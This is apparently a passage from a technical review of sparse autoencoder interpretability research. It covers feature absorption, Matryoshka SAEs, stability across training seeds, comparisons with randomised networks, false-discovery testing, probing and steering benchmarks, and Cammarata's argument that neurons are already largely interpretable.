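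The evidence that features consist of such parts is weaker. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. GPT-4o-mini matched a list of parts to the right feature 73% of the time, but it had only five options, and four were random features. It is easy to match a list that mentions scientists and Germany to Einstein if the other options are about rugby or phones. A sparse description of a direction also doesn't prove that the model builds the direction from those parts, especially since the description comes from another SAE, which is also trained to produce sparse descriptions.

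The Einstein feature can be monosemantic even if it really is made up of smaller features, though it would not be atomic. Leask and colleagues conclude that people should choose the width of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to suit their task, but they studied only two models and no very large SAEs.

### Matryoshka SAEs

One remedy is to make the general features useful on their own. Bussmann and colleagues' Matryoshka SAEs do this by adding up the reconstruction errors of nested groups of features. Leaving out a small term for reviving dead features, the loss is

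$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in M} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features and $M$ is the list of group sizes. The SAE also limits how many features can be active.

Suppose the "starts with S" feature is in the inner group and the "short" feature is outside it. On the word "short", the inner group's error is 1 if the S feature fires, because only the direction for "short" is missing, and 2 if it doesn't, because both directions are missing. Absorption still means one fewer active feature, but it now increases the inner group's error, which ordinary training doesn't penalize.

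In a toy model with a hierarchy of concepts, the Matryoshka SAE recovered both the general and the specific features, while a standard SAE of the same size showed absorption. On Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption and less overlap between decoder directions. They were also better at detecting concepts from a few features and at removing a chosen concept. As width increased, their performance usually held steady or improved, while other designs often got worse.

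Matryoshka SAEs have slightly higher reconstruction error than ordinary SAEs, take somewhat longer to train and show more feature hedging. Nesting also helps only if the general feature is in an earlier group than the specific one. If both are in the same group, the loss gives no more protection than an ordinary SAE's. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting does not guarantee the same features from one training run to the next.

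### Changing only the random seed

If SAEs discovered a model's real features, two runs on the same data should find nearly the same ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tested this by changing only the random seed, which sets the SAE's initial weights. Paulo and Belrose paired the features of two SAEs one-to-one so that the pairs were as similar as possible. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner whether they compared encoder weights or decoder directions, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

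Two SAEs with 32,768 features trained on Pythia-160M shared only 42% of their features, and SAEs with 131,072 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight. Overlap increased with longer training and decreased with SAE width. ReLU SAEs shared more features than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies had found over 90% agreement for smaller ReLU dictionaries.

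The unshared features were harder to explain on average than the shared ones, but some had very good explanations. One, with a detection score of 0.87, fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its closest match in the other SAE had a low-scoring explanation about characters inside longer words. A feature with a good explanation may therefore not appear in a second training run.

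Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, got a more encouraging result from 96 SAEs trained on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none.

Removing unstable features affected the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones did, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for how rarely they fire. The unstable features also tended to respond to superficial patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their explanations, compared with 11% for stable features.

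Gerasimov and colleagues think many unstable features are different ways of dividing the same part of activation space, just as different sets of axes can describe the same room. Unstable features from different runs spanned similar spaces, even though the individual features differed. But those spaces cover about 60% of the available dimensions, so they would probably overlap a fair amount anyway. The explanation is plausible, and would mean that the group of features is real but each member is partly arbitrary.

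### Changing the amount of data

Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activation vectors with versions trained on 500 million. They used the same definition of a shared feature as Paulo and Belrose. They also counted how many features had the same partner by encoder and by decoder, regardless of how similar the feature and its partner were. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-2B.

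| SAE design | Training vectors | Same partner by encoder and decoder | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 million | 76% | 28% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83% | 41% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85% | 47% |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83% | 29% |

At 25 million vectors, the SAE's reconstruction was already close to the full version's, but most of the features still did not match. Low error is therefore very poor evidence that an SAE has settled on particular features. Having the same partner is also weak evidence that two paired features respond to the same things. In one such pair with middling similarity, one feature responded to medical topics and the other to mathematical expressions and code.

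Even these figures may overstate how many features independent runs share. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the matching features have the same position in both dictionaries. This is very unlikely unless the runs started from the same initial weights, in which case some features would match because of that shared start. However, a short run's overlap should be compared with the overlap between two full-length runs with different seeds, rather than with 100%. If those runs shared only 40% of their features, 29% would be a fairly good result for a short run.

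### The case for stable features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that all this variation is compatible with a single underlying set of features. They assume that each activation vector is a sum of a few directions, called atoms, from a large, fixed list. Their first theorem establishes that this list is unique in a strong sense: no other dictionary can describe every input exactly with fewer active features, and any smaller dictionary that describes every input exactly must use at least twice as many active features on some inputs.

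The theorem is compatible with the blue squares example, where combined features were sparser, because the theorem requires the strengths of the concepts to vary freely and the example does not. A single "blue square" direction fixes the ratio of blue to square, so it cannot reproduce both a faintly blue square and a vividly blue one. Combining concepts into one feature works only when they occur at fixed relative strengths or when some error is acceptable.

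Their second theorem concerns dictionaries too small to hold every atom. If $p_i$ is the share of inputs that contain atom $i$, a dictionary with $m$ features approximately recovers the atom whenever

$$p_i \geq C\, T(m)$$

where $T(m)$ is the sum of these shares for all atoms outside the $m$ most common, and $C$ is a constant. As $m$ grows, $T(m)$ shrinks, so wider dictionaries should keep the common atoms and add rarer ones. The result holds if the SAE has the right sparsity, comes close to the lowest possible error, and sometimes sees each atom without each of the others. A third theorem extends the result to hierarchies, where it predicts that wide enough dictionaries recover when the general concept and the specific ones are present.

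Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They trained SAEs with widths from 512 to 131,072. In the SAEs with 4,096 features, 73% of the decoder directions for one model and 69% for the other had a match in all five wider SAEs. Matching features by when they fired gave 60% and 66%.

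They also trained SAEs with 16,384 features on different collections of text. Between 26% and 59% of the feature directions matched across collections. With principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions along which data varies most, no more than 15% matched, so similarity between the collections is unlikely to explain the SAE matches.

One test repeats the first-letter problem. The table shows how often the best feature for words beginning with "a" fired on words with three different openings.

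| Dictionary width | Active features per text | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The general feature almost disappeared at the middle width, where narrower features took over most of its cases, and then came back. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller dictionaries as many active features as the largest one, the dip went away. This suggests that splitting resulted mainly from allowing too few active features, and that researchers could avoid it without a nested design.

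Polysemantic features separated in a similar way. One feature in a dictionary of 4,096 fired on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. The widest dictionary had separate features for these. Peng and colleagues call the mixed feature a molecule, and expect molecules to break into atoms as dictionaries grow.

### Where the findings conflict

The headline figures look contradictory, but they mostly answer different questions.

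| Study | What changed | Activations | Similarity required | Features that recur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Seed | Llama 3 8B | Encoder and decoder | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Seed | Pythia-160M | Encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | Seed | GPT-2 | Decoder | 75% |
| Ghosh and colleagues | 50 or 500 million vectors (BatchTopK) | Gemma-2-2B | Encoder and decoder | 29% |
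| Peng and colleagues | Width, from 4,096 upwards | Embedding models | Decoder | 69–73% |
| Peng and colleagues | Training texts | Embedding models | Decoder | 26–59% |

Peng and colleagues' 70% is a share of the narrow dictionary, or about 2,900 features. That is 2% of the widest dictionary, and the result doesn't show whether the other 98% would reappear in another run. Paulo and Belrose counted every feature in a wide dictionary, including the rare ones that should be least reliable under the theory. The theory also doesn't guarantee that the shared fraction stays high as dictionaries widen. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common atom is proportional to $1/i^2$, making the dictionary four times as wide only doubles the number of atoms it is guaranteed to recover, so the guaranteed share halves.

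Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable features fired more than twice as often as unstable ones, as one would expect if SAEs reliably find common concepts and divide up the rest differently in each training run.

Features with similar directions can also behave very differently. The "a" feature at width 2,048 pointed almost exactly the same way as the one in the widest dictionary, yet it missed most words beginning with "ab", "ap" and "as". The two would count as the same feature if compared by decoder direction, so comparing activations gives better evidence for the theory, and the result is still 60% or more.

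Leask and colleagues and Peng and colleagues disagree mainly about how to interpret the data. Both found that many features of a narrow SAE closely resemble features of a wider one. But Leask and colleagues' SAEs for GPT-2 had about 35 to 44 active features at every width, while Peng and colleagues raised the number from 32 to 128 as width increased. The combined features that Leask and colleagues found could therefore result from too much sparsity rather than being an inherent property of wide SAEs.

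Two theoretical results about absorption conflict. Chanin and colleagues' proof assumes that both concepts always have the same strength, so absorption has no downside. Peng and colleagues' theorem for hierarchies lets the specific concept be stronger than the general one. Complete absorption would then require the general feature to have a negative activation, which an SAE does not allow. Real models probably fall between these assumptions, and the toy experiment with varying strengths suggests that partial absorption would remain.

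The effect of sparsity is also disputed. Paulo and Belrose found that increasing the number of active features in SAEs trained on Pythia-160M reduced the overlap between seeds. If runs disagree because their SAEs are too sparse to separate the atoms, the overlap should have increased. The Pythia SAEs may already have had enough active features, or the atomic theory may describe embedding models better than the activations inside a language model. Peng and colleagues have not yet tested the theory on residual streams, where researchers have found most of the absorption.

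## Whether a coherent feature shows how the model works

A feature that fires only on the word "trainers" is monosemantic if single words count as concepts. It may still reveal nothing about what a model has learned, because a network with random weights also receives the word as input and can pass it on. Researchers have run the usual tests on random networks to find out how much the results depend on learning. They have also asked whether features help with practical tasks, such as detecting harmful requests or steering a model's output.

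### Features from untrained models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised versions of the same models. Each SAE had 64 features for every dimension of the activation vector, with 32 features active on each token. They sampled 100 features per SAE, used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to explain them, and scored the explanations mainly by fuzzing.

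The versions differed in their embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input) and in their other weights. The last column describes the results for the largest model.

| Version | Embeddings | Other weights | Explanation scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned | Well above chance |
| Randomised except embeddings | Learned | Random, on the same scale as the learned ones | Similar to trained |
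| Fully randomised | Random, on the same scale as the learned ones | Random, on the same scale as the learned ones | Similar to trained |
| Before training | Initial values | Initial values | Similar to trained |
| Control | A new random vector each time a token appears | Learned | Near chance |

The scores separated trained from random models somewhat better at 70 million parameters than at larger sizes, and in 2023 Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference for one-layer models. The problem is therefore worse in larger models, which people most want to understand. It persisted when Heap and colleagues trained some of the SAEs on ten times as much text.

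The control helps to explain the result. It had learned weights but scored near chance, so a high score seems to require mainly that a token has the same vector each time it appears. Random layers preserve this consistency. Suppose a layer's input is a sum of concept directions $v_j$ with strengths $a_j$. Multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$W \sum_j a_j v_j = \sum_j a_j\,(W v_j)$$

The multiplication changes each concept's direction but not its strength, so an SAE may find the same concepts afterward. Real layers are not linear, but in toy experiments Heap and colleagues found that small random networks with a ReLU also preserved this structure and sometimes made their inputs look sparser. They leave open which of these two effects matters more in random transformers.

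Many features of the random models were very simple. One feature from the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model had "trainers" in all its top examples, and another had "papers". Heap and colleagues measured this simplicity with the entropy of each feature's activation across tokens:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

where $p_t$ is token $t$'s share of the feature's total activation in its top examples. A feature that fires on one token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits.

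Entropy increased from layer to layer in the trained models, but in the randomised ones it was generally lower and didn't increase in this way. Some features of the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model fired on many different tokens and still had good explanations, whereas in the randomised versions, features that fired on more varied tokens tended to have worse explanations. Training therefore produces features that random networks lack, but an average explanation score doesn't reveal them. Entropy alone would be a poor replacement for that score, since a feature for both Socrates and Los Angeles also has higher entropy than one for only Socrates.

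Heap and colleagues point out that a random network does perform a basic computation, because it passes on the structure of its input, and that an SAE may be describing this correctly. They do not claim that SAEs fail to capture what trained models learn. In chess models, by contrast, Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, may not be sparse in the way that concepts in language are. If so, random networks look interpretable mainly when the input already contains the concepts in an easily recoverable form.

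### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the model. They froze the decoder directions at random values throughout training in one version, and the encoder weights in another. A "soft-frozen" version let each decoder direction move, but kept its cosine similarity with its random starting direction at 0.8 or above.

The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 on Gemma-2-2B. Concept detection is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the best feature for each concept, where guessing scores 0.50. Causal editing swaps feature activations between words such as "Paris" and "Tokyo". A good edit changes one fact, such as the country the model names, and leaves others unchanged, such as the language people speak there.

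| SAE | Variance explained | Concept detection | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Explanation scores were also close, averaging 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that none of these measures can confirm that an SAE has found meaningful features. They describe this as a criticism of the measures, not of SAEs.

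Korznikov and colleagues' headline figures use the best frozen version of the SAEs for each measure. This makes the frozen SAEs look slightly better than they are, because no single version did well on every measure. They also tested for significance, using three training runs of each SAE. The fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for concept detection and 20 of 30 for causal editing.

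The soft-frozen SAE is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of $\sqrt{1-0.8^2} = 0.6$ with a concept perpendicular to that starting point, about 30 times the typical overlap between two random directions in Gemma-2-2B. The SAE's encoder, which determines when each feature fires, is trained without this constraint. The SAE with a frozen encoder is a better test of whether random firing rules look meaningful, and only about 30% of its features had explanation scores above 0.7.

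Still, the scores depend surprisingly little on the directions an SAE learns. Raising the required cosine to 0.95 lowered concept detection only from 0.66 to 0.64, and causal editing from 0.73 to 0.68. Korznikov and colleagues think the SAE's size explains much of the concept-detection result, since some of its 73,728 features will match almost any concept by chance. Having many features may also make causal editing easy, because the features to swap are chosen by training, which can combine many poor features to get the same effect as one good one.

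Ordinary training may leave features closer to random than people assume. After 10% of training, one fully trainable SAE already explained 82% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, but its decoder directions typically still had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with their starting points. This could help explain why SAEs trained from different seeds often learn different features.

### Testing explanations against chance

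In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it tested a very large number of points in the brain without correcting for chance results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research has similar problems. It recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, reported with a measure of uncertainty and a comparison against networks that lack the mechanism it describes.

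The simplest version of this comparison applies the same method to the trained network and to $B$ randomised copies. If $n$ of the copies score at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1+n}{B+1}$$

Even 20 copies can give a result below the usual threshold of 0.05, because the smallest possible p-value is then 1/21, or about 0.048.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares linear probes on trained models with probes on 100 randomised copies of each model. On every layer of BERT, probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than guessing, but not significantly better than probes on the randomised copies. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better than those on the randomised copies only in the middle layers. The other layers can still contain information about parts of speech, because much of it is already in the token embeddings and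 the test measures what the trained layers add.

Place names gave a more positive result. A probe on Pythia-160M's embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in the places' latitude and longitude. The figure fell to about 38% after random layers. Trained layers did slightly better than random ones at first and clearly better by the end. Comparing the final layer only with guessing would have greatly overstated how much geographical knowledge the model's layers added. SAE features could easily mislead in the same way.

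The paper distinguishes four sources of error: limited data, explanations that fit the network poorly, several explanations that fit equally well, and measurements of something other than what the claim is about. Heap and colleagues' result is mostly an example of the fourth, because researchers often want to know what the model has learned, and explanation scores do not measure that.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* considers it a deeper problem that several explanations may fit equally well. Suppose a network copies its input, which is 0 or 1, into two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. An explanation that mentions only A predicts every output correctly, as does one that mentions only B, and neither is simpler. But if someone sets A to 1 when the input is 0, the network outputs 1, while the explanation that mentions only B predicts 0. Researchers therefore have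 to intervene on units, not just observe when they fire, to find out which ones the network uses.

### How many features pass a false-discovery test

The problem of multiple comparisons is especially serious for SAEs. If a researcher checks 32,000 features for a link with sentiment, many will appear to have one by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, addressed this with a method called knockoffs. For each feature, the method generates an artificial copy with the same pattern of correlations with the other features, but with no information about sentiment that the original features lack. A classifier then uses all the originals and copies together to predict sentiment. Feature $j$ gets the score

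$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|$$

where $\beta_j$ is the weight that the classifier gives the feature and $\tilde{\beta}_j$ is the weight it gives the copy.

For an irrelevant feature, the copy is as likely to get the larger weight as the original. Irrelevant features should therefore have about as many large negative scores as large positive ones, so the number of large negative scores can be used to estimate how many of the large positive ones are false. Enkhbayar set the target for false discoveries at 10% and tested the 512 most active of 32,768 features from Pythia-70M on 4,096 sentences from film reviews. The method selected 129 features, all with scores of at least 0.158. To meet the target, no more than 11 features could have scores of −0.158 or below.

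Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the features tested carry real information about sentiment and that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations, but the test does not support calling them noise. A feature that accurately detected verbs or Arabic script would fail it. The test also measures what each feature adds to the others, so two features that detect praise equally well could both fail because either makes the other unnecessary. SAEs have many such overlapping features.

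Even the 10% target is uncertain, because the method assumes the researcher knows how the features are distributed. Enkhbayar approximated their distributions with a bell curve, but one of the three highest-scoring features was active on only 5% of inputs, so its distribution is nothing like a bell curve. The general approach is promising, but it was tested on only one small model and one task, and the number of features that pass is very weak evidence of how many are monosemantic.

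### Small changes to the input

A feature that reflects how the model works should change little when the input changes in a way that doesn't affect the model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2025 study by Li and colleagues that found SAEs to be sensitive to adversarial changes (input changes designed to cause a failure).

Thresholds are one reason to expect this. Suppose a feature fires when the dot product of its encoder weights and the activation vector exceeds 2. If the dot product is 2.1, a 5% drop switches the feature off. In a TopK SAE, a feature can also switch off because another feature becomes slightly more active and takes its place in the top k.

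Adversarial changes show the worst case, not how often features change under ordinary rewording. Klotz and colleagues made less extreme edits to images, which still switched on or off some features for attributes the edits had left unchanged. But a change in features is a fault only if the model's behaviour stays roughly the same. If a new word changes both the features and the answer, the features may be tracking the model correctly.

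### Detecting concepts in difficult conditions

If SAE features correspond to the concepts that a model uses, they should make it easier to build classifiers from the model's activations. An ordinary linear probe can use every number in the activation vector, including ones that only happen to correlate with the label in the training data. A classifier limited to a few meaningful features might rely less on these chance correlations and so work better on unfamiliar data.

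In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared SAE-based classifiers with simpler methods in difficult conditions where they expected SAEs to have an advantage. According to their own summary, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, SAE probes did not consistently beat the baselines. Early results often looked promising, but the improvements disappeared when the researchers tried hard to find a strong baseline. Simple methods also gave results similar to those of SAEs in finding spurious correlations and low-quality data. The researchers do not rule out that SAEs are useful for other tasks.

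In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result for a task directly relevant to safety. They trained classifiers to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, then tested them on new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Linear probes were nearly perfect, and SAE-based classifiers did worse. Partly because of this result, the team lowered the priority of SAE research.

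These studies are good evidence that SAEs are not the best tool for building classifiers when labelled examples are available, but much weaker evidence about whether features have one meaning. In an online discussion of the DeepMind results, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that even an SAE that perfectly decomposed a model's activations into understandable parts might not produce classifiers that generalise better. For example, an SAE could have separate monosemantic features for weapons, fraud and threats, and a classifier built from them could easily miss a request for help with stalking.

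One of the DeepMind researchers replied that a slightly worse result would have been acceptable, but that such a large gap suggested the SAE had not found the right concepts. Either harmful intent is not really one of the model's concepts, or the SAE failed to find it. Another participant in the discussion with Marks developed the first possibility. The model may have a concept that correlates at 0.98 with harmful intent as the benchmark defines it but is not quite the same. A linear probe learns the benchmark's definition from the labels, whereas an SAE may learn the model's version and lose accuracy as a result. Testing whether features predict the model's behavior, such as whether it refuses a request, would be more informative.

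The SAE-based classifiers also start at a disadvantage because an SAE calculates its features from the activation vector. The features cannot contain information that the vector lacks, and they usually lose some that it has. SAEs could therefore improve a classifier only by helping it ignore irrelevant information.

Marks proposed a fairer test, in which people read what the features mean and decide which ones a classifier may use. He had tried this on short biographies, where gender was a misleading clue to a person's profession. People who know this can remove the gender-related features without examples labelled by gender. The method depends on features meaning what people think they mean, so it tests meaning more directly than ordinary probing. However, deleting gendered words also worked well, and Marks accepted that this made the task weaker evidence.

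Later results have not clearly reversed these findings. In Korznikov and colleagues' 2026 experiments, trained SAEs detected concepts only slightly better than partly random ones. Fereidouni and colleagues found results more favourable to SAEs when removing concepts, but they compared SAE features with a model's own units, not with linear probes.

### Steering a model's output

Steering tests whether a feature affects the model in the way its label suggests, which random text correlations alone would not guarantee. *AxBench* (2025) compares ways of making a model include a chosen concept while it follows an instruction. As Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe the scoring, a language model rates each response 0, 1 or 2 for the concept ($c$), the instruction ($i$) and fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

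$$S = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

If any of the ratings is 0, the overall score is 0. The table shows how this works for a model that has to write a poem while someone steers it towards baseball.

| Response | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good poem about baseball | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A good poem with a forced mention of baseball | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| A good poem about something else | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
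| Clumsy remarks about baseball, not a poem | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

*AxBench* found that simple baselines beat SAEs, and that asking for the concept in the prompt worked much better than SAE steering. Prompting is hard to beat because developers train these models to follow instructions, but it is clearly the better method for someone who only wants the model to write about a concept such as baseball.

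Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that the features' labels were part of the problem. *AxBench* used labels from Neuronpedia, a website with machine-written explanations of SAE features. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched features to the tags that people had given posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball". They looked for features that fired often in posts with a tag and rarely in others. They kept up to 50 of the best matches for each forum and layer, then used them to steer Gemma-2-9B.

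On several forums, these features did worse than prompting but about as well as LoRA did in *AxBench*. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights. Jørgensen and Hansen chose the steering strength separately for each feature, whereas *AxBench* had used one setting for all. This difference probably doesn't explain most of the improvement, because 100 random features with Neuronpedia labels still scored about as badly as in *AxBench*. But the new labels were simpler, and prompting also scored better with them, so some of the improvement may come from easier concepts.

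Jørgensen and Hansen filtered the features with a score designed to predict how well each would steer. Leaving out this filter made the results only modestly worse, so features chosen purely for the text that activates them still tended to push the model's output towards the same topic. This is fairly good evidence that a coherent feature can show something about the model as well as the text. But the SAEs had about 131,000 features each, and the result concerns only the small number that best matched a tag, so it is weak evidence about a typical feature.

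A feature can also get a high steering score without having a single meaning. If it pushes the model towards both baseball and cricket, a judge looking only for baseball could still give it full marks. A feature with one clear meaning may score low because turning it up too far damages the model's writing. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as a kind of controlled damage.

Steering shows what happens when someone forces a feature to be active, often more strongly than it ever is in ordinary text. The model may not use that feature in normal operation. Ablating a feature on ordinary inputs, as Chanin and colleagues did with the feature for "short", tests more directly whether the model relies on it.

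## Whether neurons were polysemantic in the first place

Even when feature extraction works, researchers end up studying an approximation of the model instead of the model itself. Most accepted this because the model's neurons seemed too mixed to study directly. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and others had misread the early evidence, and that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Cammarata had helped produce some of that evidence. He studied InceptionV1 with Olah, and later started the OpenAI project that used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL. He calls the essay informal and its main claim a working hypothesis.

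Cammarata now works at Goodfire, which explains in *intentional design* that its business is interpretability. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed a possible acquisition or partnership with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Goodfire benefits if models turn out to be easy to interpret, which makes independent checks of its results more valuable than usual but doesn't make the results wrong.

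### The cat and car neuron again

Olah and colleagues rejected the idea that the cat and car neuron detects something cats and cars share. But Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape that both have, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a Newsroom America summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

This proposal can be tested in the same way as the suggestion that such a neuron detects sleekness. A neuron for V shapes should also fire on open collars and paper aeroplanes, and it should fire less on cats and cars photographed from angles that hide the shape. It is also unclear how a V shape would explain the cat legs on Olah and colleagues' list. The V-shape and polysemantic accounts may both be partly right. The neuron could have first detected a V shape and later gained separate connections from detectors for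 cat faces and car fronts. The shape would then explain why the same neuron came to detect both cats and cars, but the neuron would still be detecting two kinds of object.

Cammarata also reinterprets the circuit that introduced the idea of superposition. In this circuit, a car neuron feeds several neurons that mostly respond to dogs. If the network were storing the car signal in the dog neurons, some later neuron would have to recover it by combining them. Cammarata reports that none does. He and Olah found the circuit in 2019, and he has never seen another like it and knows of no other published example. If he is right, the best-known example of superposition in a real circuit does not show superposition. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues still show that superposition can happen, but not that it explains the neurons people found confusing.

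Cammarata's most informative experiment was to retrain InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. He kept the size and training data the same, but added architectural changes that researchers have since adopted to help deep layers learn. He found 99% to 100% of the neurons in the retrained network's last layer easy to interpret. Since the two networks are the same size, a shortage of neurons can't have been the main reason the original neurons were hard to interpret.

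This is weaker evidence about language models. InceptionV1 has 1,024 neurons in its last layer and sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, so it has room for about one neuron per category. A language model deals with far more concepts. Cammarata partly answers this objection by training versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller versions, he says, neurons covered broader concepts, such as all cars, instead of unrelated ones. The toy networks could not merge concepts this way, because their made-up concepts had nothing in common. A network trained on real photographs can save neurons by ignoring the differences between types of car, so it may have less need for superposition.

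Other studies of image models suggest that neurons are harder to interpret than some alternatives. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) found that SAEs could decompose some of the network's polysemantic neurons into more monosemantic features. This doesn't settle whether those neurons combined unrelated concepts, since SAEs also split broad but coherent ones. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that explanations based on the neurons of AlexNet, an older image classifier, were less complete and less interpretable than those based on the principal components of its activations. AlexNet lacks the later improvements that Cammarata credits, but the result is hard to reconcile with his view that even the original InceptionV1 was not really tangled.

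### How neurons acquire related triggers

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to a process he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron adds triggers close to ones it already has. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". The full phrase does not contain "iy", so someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it had two unrelated triggers.

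This account makes different predictions from superposition. If a network combines concepts in a neuron only because they rarely interfere, the combinations should look arbitrary. If neurons grow by offshoots, each new trigger should resemble an existing one and appear after it in training. Cammarata says he has found this offshoot pattern everywhere he has looked. He also retrained InceptionV1 with its original architecture and followed the least legible neurons he could find. They too had expanded into neighbouring concepts, though too far.

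With enough steps, a chain of resemblances could connect almost any two concepts. "iy" is close to "diy", and "diy" is close to "do it yourself", but the first and last have nothing obvious in common. Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators found patterns even in examples chosen by random directions, so being able to think of a link between two triggers is weak evidence that they are related. One could test this by mixing real pairs of triggers with random pairs and asking judges which are related. The order in which triggers appear during training is better evidence, because an observer can't invent it afterwards.

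Offshoots also hinder interpretation less than superposition does. Knowing one of a neuron's triggers helps a lot in guessing the others if they are offshoots, but not at all if the combination is arbitrary. Still, a neuron that fires on both "iy" and "do it yourself" can mislead someone who knows only one of those triggers.

### Counting jobs by pole

For language models, Cammarata's headline estimate concerns Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. He counts poles instead of neurons. The neurons described at the start use a ReLU, so their activations are never negative. Those in many recent models multiply two numbers:

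$$a = \text{SiLU}(g \cdot x) \times (u \cdot x), \qquad \text{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the layer's input, and $g$ and $u$ are learned lists of weights, called the gate and up weights. The SiLU is a smooth version of the ReLU. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero.

| Gate value ($g \cdot x$) | Up value ($u \cdot x$) | Activation |
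|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 |
| −3 | 2 | −0.28 |
| −3 | −2 | 0.28 |

A positive gate value lets the neuron fire strongly in either direction. Its positive and negative activations are its two poles, which can have different triggers. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones, that about 7% have two related functions, and that 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

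Counting by pole is reasonable, since a neuron's two poles push the model in opposite directions and an SAE feature has only one pole, but it affects what the number means. DeepTech's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026), a Chinese news report, says in its headline that the functions of 90% of neurons can be explained. If 90% of poles have one main job, and a neuron's two poles are independent in this respect, then 81% of neurons have one main job at each pole, and those two jobs may be unrelated.

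None of the three categories is for poles with two *unrelated* jobs. Such poles would have to be among the 2% to 4% that are not understood, or count as having one main job if the other is minor. Cammarata gives a reason to distrust apparent cases. His team's tool reported unrelated jobs for a neuron that responds to the Titanic, but the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool missed this because it used only the preceding text.

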